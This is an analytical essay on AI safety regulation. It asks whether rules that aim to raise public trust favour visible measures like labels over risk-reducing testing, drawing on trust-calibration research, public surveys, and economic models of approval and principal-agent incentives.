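# When Safety Rules Aim to Raise Trust Rather Than Reduce Risk

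## What trust is, when it is well placed, and what a safety rule can aim at

Safety rules are requirements that governments place on a product, or on the firms that make and sell it, to keep it from harming people. Car makers must fit seat belts, and drug companies must run trials before they sell a medicine. Lawmakers sometimes also argue that people avoid technologies they distrust, so a rule that reassures them will help a useful technology spread. Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rest partly on this argument. It may well be sound, since people often trust a product because somebody has made it safe. But a rule can also raise confidence without making the product safer, or improve the product without anybody noticing. Lawmakers who aim at confidence may therefore prefer visible measures to ones that lower risk, and leave people trusting a system more or less than it deserves.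 Most of the terms needed to assess this concern come from researchers who studied pilots, ship crews and factory operators.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that is the usual starting point, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Someone who already knows the answer, or who loses nothing if it is wrong, doesn't need trust.

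Other writers had used "trust" to mean a willingness to take a risk, or the act of taking it. Lee and See instead describe a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. They use "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for the act of following the system's advice or letting it do the job.

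Trust and reliance are worth separating because other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or decide that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Her confidence in her own skill also affects her choice. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. People may also rely on a system more than they trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers on people taking advice from AI, points out that a person may think little of a system and still have to use it, as a patient might who cannot see a doctor for three weeks. So a survey showing that trust has risen does not establish that people use the product more, let alone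 that they use it well.

Trustworthiness covers the qualities of a system and its makers that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts them. Lee and See group the evidence for it into performance (what the system does, and how dependably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Reliability, meaning how often the system does what its user needs, falls under performance and is the easiest part to quantify.

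Few users can inspect any of this themselves, so they rely on outward signs. People trust engineers largely because of the training and regulation behind the profession, without knowing how able a particular engineer is. A safety rule can earn trust in the same way if it actually holds makers to a standard. Unfortunately, appearance can also raise trust. Lee and See cite findings that visitors trusted websites more when the pages had cool colours and a balanced layout, and that readers trusted a research article more when it included a formal photograph of its author.

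### Calibration, resolution and specificity

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See open with an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty automatic navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost the benefit of them. In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley had named these failures misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is neglect of it. They write that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is, so most of the warnings turn out to be false and people stop listening. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for how people will then perform. Abuse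 can lead to both misuse and disuse, so users are not always to blame when they rely on automation too much or too little.

Lee and See connect these failures to trust through calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Trusting the system more than its abilities justify is overtrust and may lead to misuse. Trusting it less is undertrust (their word is "distrust") and may lead to disuse. But calibration alone is not enough, as an invented example shows.

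Suppose a symptom checker app suggests a likely cause for the symptoms people type in. It is right 90% of the time on common complaints, which make up two thirds of the total, and 60% of the time on rare ones, which make up the rest. Out of 300 complaints, it gets 180 of the 200 common ones and 60 of the 100 rare ones right, which is 80% overall. Users expect it to be right 80% of the time, whether their complaint is common or rare.

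On average their trust is perfectly calibrated. Yet they trust the app ten points too little on common complaints and twenty points too much on rare ones, and nothing in their attitude tells them when to doubt it. What they lack is resolution: the degree to which trust differs between more and less capable performance. Accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and their trust does not move. They also lack what Lee and See call functional specificity, since their trust attaches to the app as a whole and not to the separate things it does. (Temporal specificity is the counterpart over time. Users would have it if their trust fell in the week that a bad update made the app worse.)

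*From Process to Evidence* (2026) assesses reliance on AI tools in legal work by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The same two rates show what the app's users lose by not knowing where it is weak. Users who think 80% is good enough will follow all 300 answers, accepting the 240 correct ones and catching none of the 60 wrong ones. If they knew where the app was weak and took the rare complaints to a doctor, they would catch 40 of the 60 wrong answers but give up 60 of the 240 correct ones. Whether that is better depends on what a doctor's visit costs and what a wrong answer does to people, but users can't make that choice until they know which answers to doubt.

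Even these better-informed users could not tell which of the rare answers were wrong. Engineers have the same problem when they use a language model's confidence scores to filter its answers, because the scores may match the average error rate and still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated this filtering with scores that separate right from wrong about as well as the literature reports. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant throwing away 52% of the correct answers.

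The invented numbers are plausible. Harada, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List*, studied 381 patients who used a symptom checker at a Japanese hospital between 2019 and 2022 and were admitted there within 30 days. The app's list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one for 55% of the patients with common diseases, who made up about two thirds of the group, and for 24% of those with uncommon diseases. Language models from early 2025 had a similar weakness. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, gave four models written cases of a common lung disease and a rare autoimmune disease. Accuracy on the lung disease ranged from 82% to 93%. On the rare disease, two of the models started at 32% and 36%, and reached 71% and 79% once they had the examination and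 test results. The study covered only two diseases, and today's models are stronger, so the gap between common and rare diseases matters more here than the exact percentages. Unlike the invented users, a real person with a headache usually does not know whether its cause is common or rare.

Trust can also have poor resolution, meaning that it differs little between right and wrong answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), physicians graded the accuracy of medical answers written by GPT-3, an early language model. Then 96 lay readers rated a selection of these answers, mixed with doctors' answers, without knowing who had written which. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, they gave the accurate AI answers 4.26 and the inaccurate ones 4.06. Asked to imagine themselves as the patient, they rated their tendency to follow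 the advice at 4.00 for accurate answers and 3.85 for inaccurate ones. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the experiment measured the readers, and it is hard to see why better-written errors would be easier to spot. Design can help somewhat. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the type of explanation they saw depended on the model's own confidence.

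Experience with a system sometimes corrects trust that is too low or too high, but Lee and See describe a loop that can keep a bad first impression in place. People who distrust a system do not use it, so they learn little about what it can do. People who trust it highly check it less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Whatever sets trust at the start therefore has some importance, and for a new product that could be a law.

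Calibration has a limit, which *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) emphasizes. We can say that trust matches reliability only if someone knows which outputs were correct and the standard of correctness stays fixed. In the paper's example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool for a path. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees to shelter her from the storm, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust was well calibrated on distance, but distance was the wrong criterion. The objection applies to advice on a career or a marriage, but mostly not to medical diagnosis, where later tests tend to reveal what was wrong with the patient. Claims of overtrust are therefore best supported where someone can check the answers.

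### What would count as success

In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. They excluded studies that changed people's trust in a system without relating it to the system's ability, because nobody can tell whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. A government that judges its safety law by a survey of public confidence likewise can't tell whether a rise in confidence is appropriate.

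Two hypothetical laws could apply to the symptom checker discussed earlier. A badge law would require every such app to carry an official seal. The seal would raise users' expectations of accuracy to 95% and change nothing else. A testing law would require the maker to find and fix the app's failures on rare complaints. Accuracy on those complaints would rise to 80%, but users' expectations would stay the same because they would never hear about the repairs.

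| | Accuracy, common complaints | Accuracy, rare complaints | Accuracy overall | Accuracy users expect | Wrong answers in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 90% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 60 |
| Badge law | 90% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 60 |
| Testing law | 90% | 80% | 87% | 80% | 40 |

Which law worked depends on whether success means more confidence or fewer wrong answers. The badge law raised confidence a great deal but removed no wrong answers, while the testing law removed a third of them without raising confidence. The badge may even do harm. A careful person who acts on advice only when she expects it to be right nine times in ten would have ignored the app before it had the badge. Now she follows it, even on the rare complaints, where it is wrong four times in ten.

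A safety rule aims to raise trust if its stated goal or measure of success is that people feel confident and use the product. It aims to reduce risk if its stated goal or measure of success is fewer or smaller harms. The same device can serve either aim. A badge, for example, could serve a rule that aims to reduce risk if lawmakers kept it only as long as it steered buyers towards safer apps and injuries fell.

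The testing law also has a weakness. Its users now underestimate the app by about seven points on average, and the careful person still ignores it although it has improved. If her alternative is a guess or a long wait, she is worse off for ignoring it. This is the reason to care about trust, but it supports trust that keeps up with reliability. Lee and See give designers the same advice: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

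Most safety laws state two aims, to raise trust and to reduce risk. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets out to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. These aims are often compatible, because the repair that makes a product safer also reassures people. But they can conflict. A regulator may have enough money for a publicity campaign or for inspectors but not for both, or may learn of a defect whose disclosure would frighten people but also let them protect themselves. The important thing about a law with both aims is which one takes priority in such cases.

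Critics of the trust aim make two claims. The first is that it steers lawmakers towards visible safeguards, which ordinary users notice, such as labels, seals and notices, even where hidden ones, such as testing or a change in design, would prevent more harm. Their reason is that a safeguard nobody notices is unlikely to change anybody's confidence. The second claim is that a trust aim miscalibrates trust, so that people trust a product more, or perhaps less, than it deserves. Either claim could hold without the other. For example, lawmakers might rely heavily on labels, and the labels might be accurate. The case for the trust aim also rests on an assumption, that safety rules change how far people trust and use a product.

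## Whether safety rules raise trust and use

According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), the European Union's AI Act rests partly on the prediction that addressing AI's risks will lead people to trust AI more, and then to buy and use more of it. Many people in Britain expect the same. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, argued that making AI "safe before sale" would build public confidence and help organisations deploy it. The government she was criticising had put off AI legislation, but its technology minister, Peter Kyle, had also told Parliament that "to take the public with us we must inspire confidence".

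The prediction holds only if a rule raises trust and the extra trust raises use. Both steps are plausible, but either can fail. A law doesn't change the trust of people who have never heard of it, and a patient may come to trust a medical chatbot but still prefer to see a doctor.

### What law can change

In *Regulating for Trust*, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2023) examined the first step using research on trust in automation. They identified 16 factors that affect trust, looked at how these influence one another, and asked how far regulation could change each. Law strongly influences some factors, such as the kinds of task that AI may perform, but has much less influence on others, such as people's awareness of complacency (checking a machine too rarely because it usually works) and of automation bias (preferring a machine's suggestion to other evidence).

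A law that forbids banks to let AI make the final decision on a loan changes the system that customers deal with. If a law instead orders banks to warn their staff about complacency, an employee may sit through the training and still approve the AI's recommendations without reading them. The framework therefore favours rules that change what AI does over rules that ask people to think differently about it, but it does not show whether any actual law has raised trust.

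*How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer, 2024), a later paper by three of the same authors, is more pessimistic. It argues that so many connected factors shape trust that a government cannot hope to influence any single one, and that it could spend its limited resources better elsewhere. The argument goes too far in this form.

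A government can raise overall trust without knowing which factor is responsible.

A rule can also lower trust. Lobel, in *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust*, warns that laws requiring firms to tell people when they are dealing with AI may make people averse to it. She thinks policy should seek the right amount of trust, which may be less than people have now.

### What people say

Most people say that regulation would make them more willing to trust AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In the survey, 84% agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws, regulations or policies were in place to govern responsible use.

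*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. They came from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part. The survey asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI, and they could choose as many answers as they liked. The most common answer was laws and regulations, chosen by 72%, up from 62% two years earlier. Procedures for appealing against an AI's decision came second, with 65%.

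The National Centre for Social Research's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which analyses the same survey, gives the wording of the options. The most popular one referred to laws that "prohibit certain uses of technologies" and guide the use of all AI. Fewer people, between 54% and 58% depending on their political views, chose an assurance that a government regulator had deemed the AI acceptable.

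In health care, Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found that people largely support the use of AI on condition that strong safeguards are in place. Their report for the Health Foundation, a British charity, is titled *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* and combines polling with workshops run by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes the workshops, which 78 people attended in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026. Accuracy was their top priority. They wanted AI tools to be at least as good as the relevant clinician, with human oversight of riskier uses such as diagnosis, and they put safety before speed. The group was too small to produce national percentages, but the workshops gave people time to explain which safeguards they had in mind.

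All this is good evidence that people want AI regulation, but much weaker evidence that they would use AI more once it was in place.

One reason is that agreeing costs nothing. The Melbourne survey offered eight possible assurances, including staff training, human intervention and international standards, and between 74% and 86% of people agreed that each would make them more willing to trust AI. It is hard to imagine why anyone would say that monitoring a system's accuracy made her less willing to trust it. The question did not mention that a safeguard might raise the price, delay the product or work badly. (The lowest figure, oddly, was for assurance by an independent third party.)

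People may also use the question to say what they want the government to do. The National Centre for Social Research treats the answers about comfort as a measure of "preferences for regulation". Someone who dislikes facial recognition may choose the option about laws because she hopes laws will stop the police from using it. A ban would make her more comfortable but reduce the use of AI.

For some kinds of AI, survey respondents do not decide whether to use it. The British survey covered facial recognition in policing and software that assesses welfare claims. A claimant who distrusts that software usually cannot take her claim to a different welfare office. Her trust may affect how she votes or whether she appeals, which matters to a government, but the prediction is about consumer demand.

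Finally, people may want AI systems to be officially approved and still not rely on approved ones. In a King's College London poll, 76% said that AI tools used in patient care should be officially approved and regulated, even if this slowed their adoption. Yet if an AI approved by the National Health Service (NHS) disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, only 7% would follow the AI on the grounds that it might be more accurate. Another 55% would want a second doctor to review the case, which may be sensible caution.

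### What people do

In the Melbourne survey, people who considered existing AI rules adequate also trusted AI more (a correlation of 0.67) and used it more (0.45). Gillespie and colleagues conclude that an effective regulatory framework is important for adoption. However, one of the four statements they used to measure adequacy was that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with AI. Agreeing with that is close to saying that you trust AI, so the correlation with trust is partly circular.

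The remaining correlation could run in either direction. People who like AI may assume that it is under control. Among high earners, 69% considered the rules sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners. Rich and poor people in the same country live under the same laws, so unless the high earners were concentrated in a few countries, something other than the law must explain much of the gap. In the survey's statistical model, safeguards and confidence in institutions are the strongest predictor of trust, but the direction is again unclear because each person answered all the questions at one time. The model also predicts whether people accept AI in society, not whether they use it.

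People's opinions of AI rules have little to do with the rules that exist. Most respondents (83%) knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. India had no law devoted to AI, yet 73% of Indians considered the rules adequate, the highest share of any country surveyed. The share was 33% in Germany and 32% in France, which the AI Act covers, and 33% in Britain, which had no comprehensive AI law. The comparison is not a fair test of the Act, since the EU had only recently adopted it and most of its duties did not yet apply. But the share of Germans who considered the rules adequate fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2024, while the EU was negotiating the law.

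A fairer comparison would still be difficult, because distrust can itself lead to regulation. Guitton and colleagues divide the history of a regulated technology into five phases: governments leave it alone, the public becomes aware of its effects, politicians take it up, they regulate it, and the issue dies down. They argue that distrust helps move a technology from public awareness into politics. If so, countries with strict rules may be those where people already distrusted the technology, and comparing them with other countries could make a successful law look ineffective.

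The evidence also counts somewhat against the second step of the prediction, that trust increases use. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI regularly although 54% were wary of trusting it. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, people had become more worried about AI by 2024, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks had fallen from 50% to 41%. Their opinion of the rules had not changed, yet employees used AI more. In Britain, which had no comprehensive AI law, 40% of people had used a large language model by late 2024.

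Trust may still matter, since people might have used AI even more if they had trusted it. In the survey, people in emerging economies both trust AI more than people in advanced ones (57% against 39%) and are more likely to use it regularly (80% against 58%). But a free and useful tool can evidently spread among people who have doubts about it.

Of the few older technologies regulated long enough ago to judge the results, early aviation best supports the prediction. Guitton and colleagues cite an official history of American aviation policy, which found that the lack of federal rules made the public reluctant to fly and investors reluctant to put money into aircraft. The industry lobbied for regulation and got it in 1926. Commercial flying then grew, although aircraft were also improving and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic brought aviation much publicity. Part of the effect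 probably came through banks and insurers, because passengers' trust hardly mattered if an airline could not get financing or insurance.

Genetically modified crops are a less encouraging case. In 1990, before the large protests of that decade, the European Community adopted rules on releasing them. The EU replaced these with more detailed rules in 2001, but the controversy continued for years. Guitton and colleagues explain that campaigners had connected the crops to wider grievances, including the power of American companies and doubts about the independence of industry research. Assessing the crops' risks does not resolve objections to Monsanto's dominance of the market.

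Privacy law has produced a more direct dispute about whether rules increase use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, lists among its reasons the need to create trust so that the digital economy can develop. *Why Stronger Privacy Regulations Do Not Spur Increased Internet Use* (2018), by Alan McQuinn and Daniel Castro of the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued that once people have a basic level of protection, stricter rules add costs without adding much trust or use. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) found that recorded page views and online sales from European users fell by about 12% after the law took effect.

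The trust argument implies the opposite, but this finding doesn't settle the dispute. The law gave people more control over whether websites could track them, so some of the missing visitors may have refused tracking and so gone uncounted. Consent notices may also have annoyed people who trusted the websites. A law can raise trust and still lower use if it makes a product more annoying.

### The market for lemons

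An argument that begins with the economist George Akerlof's paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) supports counting confidence as a benefit of regulation better than anything in the surveys does. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

Suppose half of all used cars are good and half are bad. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner. A bad one is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to its owner. If buyers could tell the cars apart, every car would be sold. But only the owners know which cars are good, so a buyer will pay no more than the average value of $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers realise this and offer at most $4,000, so only the bad cars are sold.

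The buyers have good reason for their distrust, but it prevents half of the worthwhile sales. An inspection that kept bad cars off the market would allow good cars to sell for up to $10,000 again. Trust and use would both rise, and the trust would be deserved. Akerlof mentioned guarantees, brand names and licences as ways markets deal with the problem, so solving it does not always require a law.

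### How approval can create confidence

Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, but often nobody, including the maker, knows how well a new drug works until somebody tests it. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff built a mathematical model for products of this kind in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (2010). The working version, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), gives the full derivation. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a safety commission for mortgages and credit cards, and the three political scientists wanted to know what such a body might do besides preventing harm.

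The model has one firm and one regulator. Neither knows the product's true quality, but each has prior beliefs about it, an estimate made before any tests. We can think of this estimate as a record of past trials. Suppose a better product has 2 successes in 6 trials, for an expected quality of 2/6, or 0.33, and a worse product has 1 success in 6, or 0.17. The firm knows which of the two it has, while the regulator knows only how common each kind is.

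The firm can test its product up to twice, in public and at its own expense, and then submit it for approval or withdraw it. Each test adds one trial to the record, and a successful test also adds one success. The regulator approves the product if it expects the quality to be above a threshold, which we can set at 0.35.

| Test results | Better product | Worse product |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
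| One failure | 2/7 = 0.29 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| One success | 3/7 = 0.43 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| One success and one failure | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Two successes | 4/8 = 0.50 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

Neither product meets the threshold without a test. The better one passes after one success, even if it also has one failure. The worse one needs two successes in a row. Going by their records, the better product has about a 52% chance of passing within two tests, and the worse one about 5%.

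The regulator can't tell the two kinds of product apart, although these figures assume it can. If both kinds are equally common, a product that has passed one test is twice as likely to be the better kind as the worse, because the better kind passes twice as often. Its expected quality is 0.38, which is above the threshold, so the regulator approves it. As a result, some of the worse products are approved after one lucky test.

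If fewer than about 29% of products are the better kind, products with a single successful test are no longer good enough on average to approve. Depending on the costs of testing and submitting, the regulator may then reject some of them at random, which discourages firms with worse products from seeking approval, or it may require a second test. Either way, it will sometimes reject better products and approve worse ones.

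The regulator's veto makes the firm run tests. Tests cost money and do not improve the product, so a firm that could sell without approval would skip them. The test results also help people other than the regulator, such as doctors choosing between drugs.

In the rest of the model, each person uses one approved product at a time and learns about it from experience. She leaves it when her estimate of its quality falls too low compared with what she expects from the next-best product. Because approved products have been tested, she is less uncertain about the alternatives. According to Carpenter and colleagues, she therefore leaves a poor product sooner and switches more readily to a better one. She may even choose an approved product over an unapproved one that looks slightly better at first.

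Safety rules could raise use by narrowing the range of quality, even if average quality hardly changed. Suppose that untested painkillers work from 20% to 100% of the time, and 60% on average. After an approval process, the ones on sale work from 50% to 70% of the time, still 60% on average. A cautious patient who refused to risk getting the worst of the untested drugs may now be willing to take an approved one.

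Carpenter and colleagues make the stronger claim that the effect also appears among people who care only about average quality, but this claim is less secure. If people can drop a disappointing product without losing anything, uncertainty can make it more attractive, because they can try it, keep it if it is excellent and abandon it if it is poor. They avoid this result by assuming that people lose something when they abandon a product. That assumption is reasonable for a mortgage or a hip implant, but less so for a free chatbot, which anyone can try for five minutes. This may help explain why chatbots spread so quickly among people who were wary of them.

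The model also assumes that extra tests reduce uncertainty, which is true on average but not for every result. In the example, a success makes the worse product's quality harder to judge because it contradicts a poor record. The standard deviation of the estimate, which measures its uncertainty, rises from 0.14 to 0.16. When the two kinds are equally common, products that have passed one test vary about as much in quality as the untested products did, but their average quality is higher, at 0.38 instead of 0.25. One or two tests are too few to narrow the range much, and a drug trial with hundreds of patients would narrow it far more.

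### What the result depends on

The tests have to be informative. The model assumes that their results are public and unbiased and that the firm cannot predict them. If a firm could choose an easy test, or run ten and publish the best result, a sensible user would learn very little from it. The badge law for symptom checkers, discussed earlier, would require no tests, so it might make users feel more certain without giving them any evidence.

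The regulator must also be willing to use its veto. A regulator that approves every product gives firms no reason to pay for any tests. Firms may still test voluntarily for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or pressure from large customers, but the model does not include these.

Users must also hear about the results and believe them, and the model assumes that they do. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that publicly available trial results often fail to reach the people choosing between drugs, and that much of the benefit disappears if people think the regulator is careless or colluding with the firm. This looks like a serious obstacle for AI rules, because few people have heard of any. It matters less where a professional chooses on the public's behalf. A patient can benefit from evidence about a diagnostic tool without reading it, as long as the hospital staff who choose the tool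 have read it.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out outright dangerous products and some of the costs of regulation. Many economists who are sceptical of approval rules expect them to reduce the number of products and raise prices, and so lower use. The confidence effect tends to raise use, and we need evidence to know which effect is stronger in a given market.

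Some historical evidence supports the idea that safety rules raise consumer confidence. Carpenter and colleagues cite work by the economist Marc Law (2003), who found that American states' early food regulations were associated with higher consumption of the foods they covered. These rules did not require approval for each product before sale, but they kept low-quality products off the market, and laboratories in many states tested food and additives. A later study by Law and Mindy Marks (2009) found that occupational licensing had benefited minority workers in some occupations where customers had trouble judging quality. Customers who could see that a worker had met a standard had less reason to rely on prejudice.

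The food result is probably the best support for the prediction that rules can raise use, and it comes from rules that had real effects on the product. But it is an association, and food differs from AI in many ways. People would have eaten something regardless of the law, so regulation mainly affected which foods they chose.

Even a successful approval system would not show that governments should aim to raise confidence. The regulator in the model cares only about whether quality exceeds the threshold. Confidence rises because she insists on evidence and rejects some products. A regulator whose goal was confidence could take the easier route of announcing approvals without requiring the tests. If users believed the announcements, they would switch to the approved products just as readily, at least until they learned from experience how good the products were.

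## Why a trust target favours visible measures

Whether a regulator insists on tests or merely announces approvals depends partly on what earns her credit. Economists treat such choices as principal-agent problems, in which a principal (here, the public) depends on an agent (the regulator) whose work it can only partly observe.

### One reward, several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is about jobs that involve several tasks, and it begins with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Both groups could be right, because a bonus affects how hard people work and what they work on.

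The paper proves an extreme version of the opponents' case, using the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure how quickly he finishes but not how carefully he works, and a careless job is worth nothing to her. Suppose he enjoys the work enough to put in 40 hours for a fixed fee, and will divide them as she asks. If she offers even a small bonus for speed, each hour he spends on care costs him money, so he moves all his hours to speed. She would then be paying extra for a worthless renovation, so her best contract has no bonus.

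Real builders have consciences and reputations, so few would go that far. The proof also assumes that time spent on one task is taken from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a bonus becomes more attractive when doing one task makes the other easier. A rule that every medical app must display its error rate could work like this, since the maker has to measure the rate before displaying it.

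When a law's stated purpose is public confidence, regulators have a reason to count confidence as success, because they have budgets to defend and ministers to please. A new label will show up in opinion polls much sooner than a change in how engineers test the product. If labels and inspectors are funded from the same budget, we should expect spending to shift towards labels.

As a partial remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the tasks whose results are easy to measure and another worker the rest. A government could likewise put public information and testing in separate offices, so that the testers never had to choose between the two tasks. Someone would still have to divide the budget between the offices.

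### A toy regulator

Suppose a regulator has 10 units of money. Each unit she spends on visible measures, such as labels, adds 4 points of public trust and cuts harm by 1 point. Each unit she spends on hidden measures, such as testing, adds 1 point of trust and cuts harm by 4. (All the numbers are invented.)

| How she spends the money | Trust gained | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 visible | 40 | 10 |
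| 5 visible, 5 hidden | 25 | 25 |
| 10 hidden | 10 | 40 |

If her target is trust, she buys only visible measures and prevents just 10 of the 40 points of harm she could have. She would buy only hidden measures if her target were lower risk. She need not be careless or corrupt to make either choice, because in both cases she spends every unit where it does the most for her target.

In practice, measures bring diminishing returns, so regulators choose a mixture. If people stopped noticing labels after the sixth unit, a regulator who wanted trust would put the other 4 units into testing and get 28 points of trust and 22 points of harm avoided. A law that includes some testing may therefore still aim at trust.

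Suppose the people in the example now learn from accidents as well as labels, and each point of harm avoided adds L points of trust. A visible unit then brings 4 + L points of trust, and a hidden unit brings 1 + 4L.

| L | Trust from a visible unit | Trust from a hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |

Hidden measures raise trust more than visible ones when 1 + 4L exceeds 4 + L, which happens when L exceeds 1. Above that point, a regulator chooses the same measures whether the law's stated aim is to raise trust or to reduce harm.

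The threshold is the visible measure's advantage in trust divided by the hidden measure's advantage in preventing harm. It is 1 here because both advantages are 3. If a publicity campaign raised the trust from each visible unit to 7, the advantage in trust would be 6 and L would have to exceed 2, so better publicity makes the conflict between the two aims harder to avoid.

Most safety laws aim both to raise trust and to reduce harm, in which case less learning may be enough to make the regulator choose hidden measures. Suppose she gives trust 60% of the weight and harm reduction 40%. With no learning, a visible unit scores 2.8 and a hidden unit 2.2, so she chooses only visible measures. When the amount of learning, L, is 0.5, a visible unit scores 3.1 and a hidden unit 3.4, so she switches to hidden measures.

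### When people learn little from harm

L is small when harms are rare, delayed or hard to trace.

Suppose a hidden safeguard halves the yearly chance of a disaster, from 2% to 1%. Over a four-year term, the country has a 92% chance of avoiding disaster without the safeguard and a 96% chance with it. A voter who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the government installed the safeguard should raise that estimate to only 51% after four years without a disaster, even though the safeguard halves the risk.

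People learn even less about whether a safety rule worked when the harm is delayed. If a chemical causes cancer after twenty years, the officials who allowed it may have retired before anyone counts the cases, and those who banned a similar chemical will get no thanks.

*Democracy, visibility and public good provision* (Mani and Mukand, 2007) presents a model that centres on the problem of tracing harms. A government divides its resources between two services. Voters see how each service turns out but not how much the government put into it, and the outcome depends on the government's competence, its effort and chance. Sensible voters give less weight to the outcome that depends more on chance. In a model of this kind, if chance gives one outcome four times the variance of the other, voters give it a quarter of the weight. A government that wants to look competent therefore moves resources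 to the service that voters find easier to judge.

Mani and Mukand's main example is hunger. A famine kills many people in one place within a short time, so voters notice it. Chronic malnutrition kills more people, but the deaths are spread out over time and place. Since independence, India has prevented famines very successfully but has done badly on malnutrition. In their model, more democracy at first widens the gap between the more visible service and the less visible one, because a government that faces elections cares more about looking competent. The gap narrows again in highly democratic countries.

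Many harms from AI are hard to notice, even for the people harmed. A job applicant rejected by biased software seldom finds out that software was involved, let alone that better testing would have prevented the error.

American voting records also suggest that voters give politicians little credit for prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. However, the political scientists Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg surveyed 3,000 Americans and found that 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). They also found that people vote for candidates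 who prioritize prevention.

Both findings could be right, because people may want prevention and still not know when they are getting it. Flood victims know who sent them a cheque, but nobody knows which houses a levee saved. Short thinks voters will support spending on prevention if officials explain the need for it. In the toy example, a good explanation would make a hidden unit more visible, raising the trust it brings from 1 towards 4.

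### Reassurance and comfort

The political scientist Murray Edelman reached a similar conclusion decades earlier without any mathematics. His paper *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) distinguishes between wanting resources, such as goods or freedom to act, and wanting symbolic reassurance that a threat is under control. Small, organised groups, such as the firms in a regulated industry, have precise information and pursue resources, while the much larger, unorganised public has vague information and often settles for reassurance. The economist Arnold Kling's 2010 Econlib summary of Edelman's book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) quotes its claim that in regulatory statutes "the provisions least significant for resource allocation are most widely publicized".

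Edelman (1973) explains in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* that people are eager for reassurance when they are anxious about something and cannot tell which policies would help. Gas customers, for example, would protest if a company raised its prices whenever it liked, but they accept the same rise from a public commission. Officials need not be lying, and Edelman thought the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them. He also recognised that much policy is not symbolic. Residents of a poor neighbourhood who ask for a traffic light, for instance, know whether they have got one.

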